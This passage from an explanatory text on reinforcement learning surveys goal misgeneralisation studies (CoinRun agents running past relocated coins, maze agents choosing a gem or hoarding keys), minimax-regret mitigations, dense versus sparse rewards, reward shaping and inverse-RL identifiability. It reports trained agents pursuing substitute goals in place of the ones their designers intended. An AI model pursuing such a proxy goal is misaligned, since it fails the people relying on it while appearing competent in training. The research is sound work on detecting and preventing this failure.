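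In the platform game CoinRun, the only reward was 10 for reaching a coin, which always lay against a wall at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent generally ran past it to the end. That behaviour fits both "go right" and "reach the wall", so they made the wall permeable. The agent went through it and continued right in all 114 cases. But the part of the network that estimates future reward gave its highest values at the wall, so it had generalised differently from the part that chooses actions.

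Success rates alone can hide this failure. According to *CoinRun* (2023), an agent that could not see the coin still picked it up 55.5% of the time, because the coin was often in its way. A normally trained agent did only 3.63 percentage points better.

In another test, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 cases. In a third game, the agent earned reward for opening chests and needed a key for each. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys. In levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect keys it couldn't use. Langosco and colleagues suggest that it learned to value keys partly because they are a denser target than chests. They expect such substitute goals to be denser than the intended one, or to use features that the network learns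 more easily.

More varied training helps. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, explain why rare exceptions may not be enough to stop an agent from learning a substitute goal. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and the true goal and the substitute require different behaviour in only a fraction α of training levels. An agent that always pursues the substitute then loses at most α in average return. If training only gets within ε of the best possible return, it can produce such an agent whenever α is no larger than ε.

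In their experiments, a mouse searched mazes for cheese that was usually in the top left corner. With standard training, the mouse learned to go to the corner unless about 10% of levels had the cheese elsewhere. In a similar game with a dish in place of the corner, 1% was enough to prevent this. They also tried methods that select levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible return. These worked in the corner game with the cheese elsewhere in 1% of levels, and the best version, which could calculate the shortfall exactly, worked in every game at every non-zero fraction tested, down to 1 in 100,000. But with estimated shortfalls, one of these methods did worse than standard training in the game with keys and chests.

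Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied which goals agents carry into new settings. They trained agents to find an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze, with a reward of 1 for reaching it and −0.1 for every other step. Some agents then trained on a second object. Each agent chose between the objects in 276 pairs, 100 times per pair. The choices were fairly consistent, since a single score for each object predicted the more frequent choice in 89.73% of the pairs held back for testing.

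Description length alone would not have predicted those choices. "Reach the red thing" and "reach the cross" are about equally long, but shape usually mattered more than colour, the opposite of what Langosco and colleagues found with the gem. Agents also still valued features of their first target after training on a second. Brown and Young modelled how these values change during training, and after fitting the model to agents with one target, they could predict the choices of agents with two. An observer forecasting a trained agent's behaviour therefore needs weights that reflect the network and its training history.

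Studies that compare dense with sparse training rewards and then test the agents in changed settings give mixed results:

- *SA-VLA* (2026) fine-tuned robot policies and tested them under changed spatial conditions. Dense rewards led to faster and steadier learning.
- *From Sparse to Dense* (2025) found that agents coped best with unfamiliar wall textures and varying goal locations if training began with sparse rewards and later switched to dense ones. The best time to switch was in the first third of training.
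- *Wonder Wins Ways* (2025) reports that agents trained on dense rewards performed worse when deployed in sparse-reward settings, whichever algorithm trained them.
- *Document Reconstruction Unlocks Scalable Long-Context RLVR* (2026) trained language models to put the parts of a document back in order, with either partial credit or a reward only for a perfect answer. On a separate benchmark, the two rewards worked about equally well for one model, but the sparse one was much worse for the other.

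These results mostly concern how well agents perform. An agent can fail because it is incompetent or because it pursues a different goal, so the results provide little evidence about whether dense rewards produce different goals. The document task does show how such a difference could arise, since a perfect answer is best under both rewards, but only the reward with partial credit scores a nearly correct answer above a hopeless one.

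### Equivalent rewards, different learners

The four-cell grid shows why Jenner and Gleave warned that equivalent rewards may produce different agents. Suppose a learner starts with an estimate of 0 for every action, always takes the action with the highest estimate, and updates that estimate after each step. If its first move is into a wall in A, the distance-shaped reward gives it 0.2. Bumping now has a higher estimate than any untried action, so the learner bumps forever. Under the step cost, the same bump gives −1, so the learner tries something else and eventually finds the shortest route.

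Adding 3 to the potential in every cell except G corrects the shaped reward. A bump in A then gives −0.1. No action is worth more than 0 in the long run, so the learner's initial estimates are never too low, and it keeps trying alternatives until it finds the best route. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives how such a constant shift can speed up learning. The effect of shaping depends on the learner's initial estimates and on the rewards the environment already gives.

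With sparse rewards, a learner may never begin to learn. *Refined Policy Distillation* (2025) notes that a standard algorithm can master a robot task with dense rewards but fail at the same task with sparse ones, because it first has to succeed by chance.

Some methods also change the potential during training. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) cites a 2012 result that this preserves the optimal policies. The extra terms cancel along a run if the potential added on entering a state is the same as the one subtracted on leaving it. A learner that reuses stored experience may mix old and new potentials, in which case the terms no longer cancel exactly. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that existing theory gives little direct guidance on how changing potentials interact with stored experience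 or neural networks.

The guarantee for shaping classes therefore covers an agent that computes a new optimal policy in the new environment. A network that has stopped learning keeps the policy it learned in training, and that policy may depend on which of the equivalent rewards the designer used.

### Watching the agent in several environments

Watching the agent in a new environment can rule out some of the remaining goals. If the agent in the longer corridor goes to the new end, only the 30-bit goal is ruled out and the complexity of the class barely changes. If it stops at the old end, only the 30-bit goal is left, and the class-mass figure rises from 11.7 to 30 bits. This increase of 18.3 bits is −log₂ of the 3-in-a-million probability that the agent would stop there. The increase equals −log₂ of the behaviour's probability for any new behaviour, so the class-mass rule also measures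 how surprising each observation is.

*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) shows how an observer can choose environments to narrow down the possible rewards. In one example, an agent always takes the shortest path to a square x. Perhaps only x is rewarding, or perhaps another square, y, is worth a little too. If the walls were different, the agent might go through y on its way to x, or go to y instead when x is too far away. Each choice reveals more about the relative values of the two squares.

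If the observer can design any dynamics at all, a short procedure recovers the reward. It assumes that the reward depends only on the state in which the agent arrives:

1. Pair up the states and let the agent choose between staying in one forever and moving to the other. The winners go into the next round until the best state is left. A similar knockout finds the worst state.
2. In every other state, let the agent choose between staying there forever and a gamble between the best and worst states. Adjust the odds until the agent is indifferent, which shows where the state's reward lies between the two extremes.

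One experiment can test many states at once, so the number needed grows only logarithmically with the number of states and the precision required. For 100 states and a precision of 1%, about 21 experiments are enough, seven for each knockout and seven to adjust the odds.

An observer who can change the environment only by building walls needs to see behaviour in more environments. Amin and Singh simulated ten-by-ten mazes in which one square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. After a single maze, the best estimate was off by more than 5 on its worst square. After 25 mazes, each chosen to rule out as many rewards as possible, this error was about 0.27, compared with 0.97 at best after 25 random mazes.

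*Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) studies observers who can't design environments but can watch several experts with the same reward under different dynamics. If the dynamics differ enough, watching two experts can be enough to identify the reward up to an added constant. Predicting good behaviour in a new environment requires less information, because the observer doesn't need to distinguish between rewards whose differences never affect the best action.

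Amin and Singh point out that no experiment can determine the scale of a reward or a constant added to the reward in every state. Experiments also can't rule out a constant reward, since every policy is optimal for it. Other kinds of shaping don't arise in their setting, where reward depends only on the arrival state, because γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) also depends on the departure state unless Φ is constant.

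If rewards can also depend on the action, optimal behaviour can reveal even less about them. Suppose pressing a red button always gives a reward of minus one million, every other action gives between 0 and 1, and the discount is 0.9. Pressing the button is never optimal in an environment that offers an alternative. An observer who sees only optimal behaviour can't tell whether the reward for pressing it is minus one million or minus two million, although the two reward functions are generally in different shaping classes.
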